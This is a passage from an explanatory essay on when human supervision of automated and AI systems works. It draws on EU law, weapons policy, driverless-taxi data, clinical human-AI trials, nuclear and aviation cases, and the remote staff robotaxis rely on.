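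This is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because nobody on the ship was formally punished. It instead illustrates the risk that when many people and a machine each supply part of a decision, an inquiry can excuse all of them. The military was also judging its own crew and equipment, so its verdicts on both should be treated with more caution than the recorded altitudes.

### What European law asks of an overseer

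Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
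- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

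None of this applies yet. EU legislators postponed it in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products regulated by other EU safety laws.

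In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that they share two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. Second, the policies therefore give false assurance. If officials and the public believe that a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt an otherwise unacceptable algorithm, and the agency and the vendor can later blame that person for the errors.

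Green would in effect move the burden of proof from the overseer to the institution. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this case before the agency could go ahead.

Article 14 addresses part of this criticism by placing duties on the maker as well as the user, mentioning automation bias, and requiring oversight to be effective. But being aware of a bias does not prevent it, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could supply a stop button, a manual and a training course without testing whether its customers' staff notice wrong answers. Whether Green's objection holds for the EU will depend largely on whether regulators accept that as effective oversight.

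### The case for a named person

The usual reply to Green is that removing the person could be worse. A court or a journalist can question a named official, who can explain a decision in terms of the case instead of the program's average accuracy. The official also has a reason to be careful, because they will have to answer for mistakes. Someone who has lost a benefit or been turned down for a job can ask the official to look again at evidence the program ignored. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions and a right to contest them.

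The argument about contesting a decision is the most convincing of these because it doesn't require the official to catch errors unprompted. The affected person points out the error, and there is usually time to investigate it. A right of appeal can therefore work even where routine approval fails, as long as the reviewer is allowed to reverse the decision and doesn't just run the program again.

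The argument about care is weaker. Fear of punishment may get a driver to put away a phone, but it can't help a captain notice an altitude that isn't on his screen. Blaming the individual can also make the organisation less careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second safety driver costs a company $80,000 a year for each car and prevents one death per car every 100 years. If the company expects to lose $10 million from a death, the second driver saves it $100,000 a year on average, which is more than the driver costs. If blaming the first driver would halve that loss, the saving falls to $50,000 and the company no longer has a financial reason to hire the second. Naming a person improves the incentive for care only if the organisation remains liable too.

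### Human judgment in US weapons policy

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The 25 January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows the armed forces to develop and use such weapons under certain conditions, and it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

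Developers must test the weapon realistically. If it cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Those who authorise, direct or operate any of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

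The captain of the *Vincennes* approved every shot, so the ship would have met even a stricter rule requiring human approval. This supports the directive's emphasis on exercising judgement earlier, when people have time to consider what a weapon might mistake for a target. But a commander who activates a weapon hours before it fires has to predict what it will encounter. The word "appropriate" also has no fixed meaning, so the policy can cover very different weapons, but investigators have little basis for judging a commander's conduct.

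### What a supervisor must be able to see and do

It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible only if they have evidence besides the machine's recommendation, in a place where they will look. If the large screen had shown next to the aircraft's symbol that it was climbing, the captain of the *Vincennes* could have questioned the reports in the time he had, without needing to understand how Aegis worked.

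Operators also need an action that can still change the outcome, such as refusing, stopping the machine safely or sending the case to someone else. Their employer must not punish them for using it reasonably. An operator who can only choose between accepting a doubtful recommendation and shutting down the whole plant has very little control over the cases in between.

The time available runs from when a problem becomes visible to the last moment when acting would prevent the harm. It must be long enough for nearly all trained supervisors, not just the average one, to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and act. In Tempe, a driver who was watching as the road straightened would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. That is short but feasible for someone already alert, and far too short for someone who starts to pay attention only when an alarm sounds. Distracted drivers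 in the German simulator study could take more than six seconds just to get their hands and feet back to the controls. It was therefore fair to hold Vasquez responsible for not watching, but it would have been unfair to blame her for reacting too slowly to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

A duty to watch is fair only if people can keep it up. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift with a break after two, and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Although these measures don't excuse a driver who streams a show, they make it much more reasonable to rely on a conscientious driver to keep watching the road.

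An official who must approve 200 of a program's decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the official has time to review only 28, and the agency that set the quota should be responsible for errors in the other 172.

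## When removing the human operator makes a system safer

A human operator gives little protection when an official has two minutes for a fifteen-minute review or a driver looks up a second before a crash. An employer can try to improve such jobs with more time, a second person or a clearer display. It can also stop depending on them by using *full automation*, in which nobody has to monitor the machine continuously or take over in time to prevent harm.

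The main argument for removing the operator entirely is that partial automation may be more dangerous than either manual control or full automation. Someone driving manually usually knows what the surrounding traffic is doing, and a car that can handle every situation itself does not need an attentive driver. A partly automated car depends on a driver who has almost nothing to do but must be ready to take over at any moment. If people are bad enough at staying ready, some automation could make driving more dangerous, while much more automation could make it safer than manual driving.

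### Google's employees on the freeway

Google's self-driving car project adopted this argument after watching Google employees use its software. In the autumn of 2012, it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, who merged onto the freeway by hand and then switched on the software for that part of their commute. All of them had signed a promise to pay attention the whole time, and they knew they were on camera. Even so, Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that one man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) adds that other test users napped or put on makeup.

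The project's engineers considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but suspected that getting bored people to pay attention was about as hard as getting a car to drive itself. They decided to build cars that never need a driver, both for safety and to carry people who cannot drive.

This evidence is thin because the company's account does not give the number of employees, how often they looked away or whether anyone crashed. But the employees had promised their employer they would watch the road and knew about the camera, so ordinary owners with a warning in the manual would probably not do much better.

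The test suggests that people supervise badly, but the argument also requires that the car can drive without supervision, which it could not do in 2012. The disengagement figures that Endsley used show that the project went on testing for years with people behind the wheel, with test drivers instead of customers supervising. Uber's crash in Tempe shows that supervision by test drivers can fail too.

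### When a supervisor adds more risk than they remove

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows when removing the supervisor helps. Let *p* be the rate at which the machine fails in a way that would cause an accident if nobody stepped in. Let *h* be the chance that the supervisor rescues the situation, and *e* the rate at which the supervisor causes accidents that the machine would have avoided, for example by grabbing the wheel and swerving. The accident rate with a supervisor is then

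*p* × (1 − *h*) + *e*

and without one it is simply *p*. Removing the supervisor makes the system safer when

*e* > *p* × *h*

Suppose a supervisor stops half of the machine's failures from becoming accidents but causes one accident per million hours. The first two rows of the table show the effect of improving the machine from ten failures per million hours to one.

| Machine failures (*p*) | Chance of rescue (*h*) | Accidents with supervisor | Accidents without |
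|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4 |

The supervisor performs equally well in both rows and makes as many errors, but the machine in the second row leaves fewer accidents to prevent. At two failures per million hours, the system is equally safe with or without the supervisor.

The last two rows allow for Endsley's automation conundrum, in which people become less able to take over as the machine becomes more reliable. If the chance of rescue has dropped to 0.2 by the time the machine fails four times per million hours, removing the supervisor already helps. An engineer who measured *h* on an early, unreliable version and assumed it would stay the same would keep the supervisor too long.

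Knowing that supervised cars crash more often than manually driven ones is not enough to decide whether to remove the driver or the machine. Suppose people driving by hand have five accidents per million hours. In the first row, the supervised machine has six, but the machine alone has ten, so the sensible response is to switch the machine off until it improves.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same when the supervisor leaves. Engineers usually lower *p* at that point by adding backup brakes and sensors or limiting the machine to familiar places. But the supervisor may have been doing things nobody listed, such as noticing a burning smell or refusing to set out in fog. Designers also rarely know *h* or *e*, because accident reports leave out most successful rescues.

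### Whether people improve on the machine's decisions

The same arithmetic applies when people make decisions with advice from AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In the standard units that the driving studies also used, the combination did on average 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

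The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

One group of researchers found that people made an AI's answers less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. The experimental design was the same for both tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was four points below the AI alone, because people changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

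In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. The pooled results are therefore stronger evidence against having a person review every answer than against human involvement in general. They may also overstate how well supervisors perform, because people in these experiments expected to judge every case, whereas a plant operator has to notice one fault after months without any.

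### Doctors who get better advice than they take

In newer medical studies, the AI is often the stronger partner. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, descriptions of difficult cases. Some worked without AI. The others wrote down their diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Bentegeac and colleagues also report the results of an earlier diagnostic trial by Everett and others, which tested two ways of working with AI. *RareLens* (2026) evaluated an AI system of the same name on rare-disease care and counted the cases that succeeded from start to finish.

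| Study | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and others | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

In the kidney trial, the doctors were too reluctant to follow GPT-5's advice. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers. Of the 69 answers that had been right at first, wrong advice led them to change only one. Most of Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved a dangerous command. Part of the difference may be that the doctors committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while the testers only had to click.

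In a JAMA essay of August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from studies like these that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work will probably make the care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their argument. The four expect AI to be ready to do some clinical tasks autonomously by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in this outcome. One runs a health AI company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

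The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. This is a serious limitation because a written case already contains the facts somebody thought important and usually has one right answer. A doctor on a ward must first get those facts from a patient who may have three illnesses and not remember which tablets they take. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat the human comparison group in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Some of those studies tested models that are now outdated, so the share may well be higher today.

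Two other reviews are also more cautious than the essay. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found across 52 clinical studies that AI can improve clinicians' work but that the team rarely makes full use of both partners' strengths. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, concluded that clinicians using a language model did not always do better than the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

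Records from real hospitals are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned to trust a good system or stopped looking as carefully.

When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month as before, and patients' death rates did not change.

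A randomised study of 101 general physicians gives the best reason not to remove doctors yet. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the physicians wrote treatment plans for real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They did better when they could consult GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but worse than leading AI systems alone. They often left out good advice from the AI. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's, because each included things the other missed.

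The AI systems working alone also made errors that could cause severe harm, in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases depending on the system. Most of these errors came from leaving out something important. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans. This helped when the final reviewer was a strong model, and teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work. A hospital whose doctors cannot check every recommendation could therefore have several models review one another's work instead of trusting a single system.

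### When forecasters adjust a better forecast

Most of these studies use cases that researchers have prepared. Weather forecasting allows a comparison in everyday work, where the outcome is clear a few days later. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and AFP reported in November 2026 that the center ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. Human forecasters consult these models and then decide on the official forecast, so it is a human-AI combination.

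The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that DeepMind's model had so far predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the official forecasts. For storm paths, at least, the centre would have been more accurate on average if it had published the model's forecasts unchanged.

Part of one season includes only a few storms, and a model can do unusually well on so small a sample. Forecasters also have aims other than accuracy. They tend to avoid abrupt changes between forecasts because officials are using them to plan evacuations. Someone must also decide whom to warn and explain the danger. But if the result holds up over several seasons, the centre would have good reason to let forecasters depart from the model's track only when they have evidence that the model did not use, and to record how those departures turn out.

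### How many safe miles are enough

The hurricane centre can score its forecasts within days, but a carmaker may have to wait years to learn how often its software kills. The statistics of rare events make this worse. If fatal accidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is approximately

exp(−*r* × *n*)

If a car causes *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without causing one falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. A carmaker needs about 300 million miles without a death to show, with that confidence, that its car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. That rate is close to the one for ordinary driving in the United States. A single death raises the requirement to about 470 million miles.

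That only shows that the machine meets a fixed standard. To find out whether it is safer without a supervisor, the maker has to compare two low accident rates, which takes much longer. If the rates were 1.5 accidents per million hours with a supervisor and 1 without, the maker would need nearly 80 million hours of driving under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is more than two billion miles each. Accident counts can therefore rarely settle the central question in the argument for full automation, at least before the system is in wide use.

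The calculation also assumes that the next mile will resemble the previous ones. A million sunny miles in Phoenix are little evidence of how a car will drive in snow. Woods warned in *The Risks of Autonomy* (2016) that developers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. He called this Doyle's Catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. For example, a film of a car crossing a city without help proves that it can do so at least once, on a route and a day its maker chose. Closing the gap between the demonstration and the real world is usually the harder part of the work.

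Waiting for proof can also cause harm. Google's self-driving car project, called Waymo since 2016, cites a RAND Corporation study that compared introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, introducing them earlier prevented more harm. But the argument depends on the cars being slightly safer, and it takes billions of miles of driving to establish such a small advantage.

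### What driverless taxis have shown

Waymo avoids some of this difficulty by counting injuries, which are more common than deaths. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares the taxis' crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most.

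| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| In which an airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo's count includes crashes that other people caused. In Phoenix on 16 November 2026, for example, a speeding car struck a Waymo taxi that had stopped at an intersection, and three people went to hospital (details in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*).

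The company analysed its own record, but it used crash reports that US law requires, published the data and described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Some of its advantage comes from comparison with a human average that includes drunk drivers and old cars. However, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo with recent car models and still found 90% fewer injury claims. A stronger limitation is where the taxis drive. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that they use only urban roads mapped in advance. The company's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage still too small.

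De Winter and colleagues wrote in 2022 that automation on open roads still needed some human supervision or correction, partly because computers could not read the social cues of pedestrians and cyclists. Full automation has since passed the most important test available on the streets where Waymo's taxis operate. The taxis have had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Remote staff still help them occasionally, but nobody sits ready to take the wheel.

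That test shows that the taxis are safer than ordinary drivers, but not that they are safer than the same taxis would be with an attentive person at the wheel. That second claim still relies on the evidence that people are poor supervisors.

One group of incidents is evidence against removing the driver. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights, but Waymo's taxis sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car moved off while a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars' software by mid-November 2025, and it announced a recall in December. Most of the incidents happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, the US road safety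 regulator began examining whether the repair had worked. It had opened another investigation in January, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

A person in the driver's seat could probably have prevented many of these violations, since the car had already slowed and the flashing lights were clearly visible. In the calculation above, this is a failure with a high *h*. Injury statistics can miss this risk because they don't include cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone. Because every car in the fleet runs much the same software, one fault led to violations in both Austin and Atlanta, whereas a careless driver endangers the children on one route. Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake everywhere at once, if the correction works.

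### Whether the machine can stop safely

We can infer little about aircraft or reactors from Waymo's record. Whether a system can do without an operator depends largely on whether it can reach a safe state by itself, how fast its failures become dangerous, and how bounded its environment is. The last one matters because engineers can prepare a machine only for situations they have thought of. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a paper on nuclear weapons, that systems built from fixed rules are often more reliable than people in predictable settings but do poorly in new ones. Systems that learn from data cope with more variety, but it is harder to predict where they will fail.

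| System | Safe stop | Time before a failure is dangerous | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Usually, by braking | Seconds | Closed track |
| Driverless taxi | In many places | A second or less | Mapped streets, open to anyone |
| Small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed | Only by landing | Minutes | Open sky, known airports |
| Airliner | Only by landing, perhaps hours away | Seconds to minutes | Open sky, known airports |
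| Nuclear plant | Partial, since the fuel still needs cooling | Seconds to hours | Closed site, exposed to natural disasters |

Metros are the easiest case because a train on a closed track only has to control its speed and doors, and it can nearly always brake when something is wrong. The French city of Lille has run trains without drivers since 1983. But braking still depends on the brakes receiving the command. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of its line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people.

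A taxi can also stop, which is harmless at the side of a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing. Choosing where to stop can go wrong after a crash too. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is safe after most crashes, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

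### Aircraft with fewer pilots

An aircraft cannot pull over, but whether it needs a pilot also depends on the alternative. Garmin's Autoland system, which US regulators first approved in 2020, can land certain small aircraft if the pilot collapses. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and stops on the runway.

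Without it, the passengers would have to land the aircraft. A system that failed in one landing out of ten would be unacceptable on a normal flight, but much better than relying on the passengers. Its makers also need far less evidence to show that it helps. By the same rule of three, 30 landings in a row without a failure are enough to be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten.

Its first use in a real emergency was in Colorado in December 2025, when the cabin of a twin-engined Beechcraft lost pressure and the system took over. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, which was not quite the situation the designers had in mind, but they decided to let it land.

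Airlines would like to use automation to fly with fewer pilots in the cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and some have hoped eventually to have only one pilot on board. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the results of a study of these ideas. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The risks included a pilot falling ill or asleep unnoticed, a colleague being groggy after just waking up, and having no second person to catch mistakes. The agency has therefore not moved to permit such flights.

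This caution is consistent with the argument for full automation, because removing one of two pilots leaves the aircraft only partly automated, with a lone supervisor who has even less to do and nobody to talk to. A second pilot makes a rescue more likely and corrects the first pilot's errors. In March 2015, the copilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. An aircraft that could override its pilots might have saved them, but a second person in the cockpit might have too, and airlines can already provide one.

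Removing both pilots would require a machine that can finish the flight after any failure that pilots are now there to handle. On Air France 447, the airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected, as designed, leaving the crew to fly. They should then have held a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned. A computer could do that, and would not be startled, but only because engineers have already seen this failure. The two-pilot crew is there largely for failures they haven't seen. Manual control also isn't always available as a backup. De Winter and colleagues point out that some military aircraft are too unstable to fly if the computer fails.

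### Reactors that shut down by themselves

When a failure happens too fast for anyone to respond, Bainbridge's rule was that designers should provide a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed", or not build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. This rules out the usual compromise, in which designers assign the hardest failures to an operator because they could not automate the response. An operator who cannot act in time does not make the process safer, however carefully selected and trained.

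Nuclear engineers largely follow this rule. When measurements go outside their limits, a reactor's protection system drops or drives in the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds, without an operator's approval. A common design principle is that operators should not have to do anything essential during the first half hour after a fault.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators did harm in that period. The reactor shut itself down, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water escaping through a stuck valve. The operators misread their instruments, believed there was too much water and cut the flow. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The accident belongs under *e* in the calculation. A lock that kept the pumps running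 for half an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage.

But to stay safe, a reactor needs cooling for a long time after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6% of its full heat. In March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami knocked out most of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, a few miles from Fukushima Daiichi. All four reactors had shut down automatically, but no automatic system could replace flooded motors or find another source of power. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, and brought all four reactors to a stable shutdown. Nobody had programmed that response. The staff had time to work it out because the automatic systems had handled the first few seconds.

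## The people that fully automated systems still need

The reactors at Fukushima Daini shut themselves down, but people had to restore the cooling. Even on ordinary days, machines without an operator need people to launch, repair and clean them, and to deal with situations the machines cannot handle. This support can take more people than operating the machines did.

### Aircraft without crews

*The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that systems meant to reduce the need for human operators require more people to support them. The US military ran into this problem with drones, which have nobody on board but need several shifts of operators on the ground, as well as maintainers and intelligence analysts. US Air Force officials said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, and about 300 for the larger Global Hawk.

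Only some of this work comes from removing the crew. Somebody has to maintain the satellite link, and a separate team near the runway handles take-off and landing. But the analysts are needed because the drone collects video, and a crewed aircraft that circled for as long with the same cameras would need just as many. The article doesn't compare the staff needed for each hour of video with and without a crew on board, which a fair test of the paradox would require.

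The Predator was also not very autonomous, since pilots flew it from the ground. According to the article, human handlers still controlled the vast majority of the nearly 20,000 robots and remotely operated vehicles that had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. The article's evidence is therefore mostly about removing people from vehicles rather than making the vehicles autonomous. The Global Hawk is a better test because it follows a programmed route with little manual flying. It needed more people than the Predator, but it also carried more sensors, so the extra staff may again have been needed to handle the data.

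More autonomy can still add to the analysts' work indirectly. According to the article, much of the research on self-flying surveillance aircraft aimed to put more "eyes in the sky", and each new aircraft sends back more video. Under what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the *law of stretched systems*, organisations use any improvement to work faster or do more until they are at full capacity again. If an air force halves the number of pilots each drone needs and then flies twice as many drones, it needs as many pilots as before and has twice as much video to analyse.

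### The substitution myth

The *substitution myth* is researchers' name for the idea that automating one task leaves the rest of the work unchanged. An example is the expectation that a drone needs the same staff as a crewed aircraft, minus the pilot. Bradshaw and colleagues compare writing an essay on a computer with writing it in pencil. The computer is usually faster, but using it takes different skills, and the work stops when the power goes out. They also describe a US Navy programme that began in the belief that more autonomous machines would allow large ships to sail with smaller crews. In their view, more autonomy requires different human expertise, and "not always fewer humans".

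In a chemical plant, an automatic controller might replace the operator who adjusted the valves at night. The company then needs a technician to calibrate the sensors, an engineer to update the software when the raw material changes, and someone to call when the controller stops. These people also have to coordinate with each other and with the controller, because a technician who disconnects a sensor without warning can cause a shutdown. The company may need fewer total hours of work, but the people who do it are harder to find at night.

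Bradshaw and colleagues point out that nearly all of the most challenging autonomous machines of their time, including military drones, planetary rovers and disaster inspection robots, relied on human experts. Their choice of machines partly explains this. People use rovers and disaster robots where conditions are hardest to predict, so these machines are the most likely to need experts. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that in some factory jobs it makes sense to minimise human involvement.

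In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that as machines become more capable, they need better ways of working with people. They note that pilots typically train longer to qualify on a more advanced airliner. They also cite a 2013 study in which pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five.

Johnson and Vera also discuss the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original bumped around a room at random. The later 980 model made a map, and its maker added an app that shows owners what it has cleaned and lets them schedule its work. Johnson and Vera see a general pattern here, in which developers aim for full automation and end up with collaboration. But automation also reduced the owner's work, since a few minutes with an app is much less work than vacuuming the house.

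They also compared Waymo, which had designed its cars without a role for a driver, with Tesla, whose driver-assistance system depended on one. Tesla had been selling its cars for years, while Waymo's were not yet a commercial product. Waymo now sells hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so the comparison no longer supports their argument. But its taxis still depend on people, and enough is now known about those people to test the substitution myth.

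### What remote assistants do

In *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, Salvador (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely help their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, answered that its remote staff can only offer information or advice, as a dispatcher does for a human driver.

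Waymo's remote assistants have a similar role. They wait in a pool until a car's software sends a request, rather than monitoring the cars. They might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and the assistant cannot steer or brake. A more experienced team deals with collisions, the police and towing.

As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take control of a car that has stopped or is barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February the company had never used it outside training.

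Because the assistants respond to requests, they do not have to stay alert for rare failures the way a safety driver does. But they are new to every situation and have only seconds to understand it, and Waymo measures them on speed as well as correctness. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, even though the software can reject bad advice.

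Waymo told Senator Markey that a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's US centres, and about 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Markey's office considers such delays a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But a car receiving remote assistance still steers and brakes for itself, so that limit may not apply, and nobody has established one for remote assistance.

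Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one assistant for every three cars, according to HumanProgress, though they have since relaxed the rule. HumanProgress argues that Waymo's ratio shows its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

The ratio is good evidence that nobody is driving the cars remotely, but it is a poor guide to how often they need help. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every three miles. The real rate must be lower, because nobody works nonstop, but all seven companies refused to disclose their rates.

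### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

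In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them because of ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Stopping may have kept the passengers safe, but it put people waiting for an ambulance at risk.

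Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. A queueing example with invented figures shows how a company can have enough assistants for every normal day and far too few for a blackout. The average number of assistants needed is

requests per minute × minutes per request

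Suppose a company has 600 cars, each of which needs help once an hour, and a request takes an assistant one minute on average. That makes ten requests a minute, enough work for ten assistants. The company has 15 on duty, one for every 40 cars. If the requests are independent, the standard queueing formula gives a 10% chance that a car has to wait. The average wait, including cars that don't wait, is about one second.

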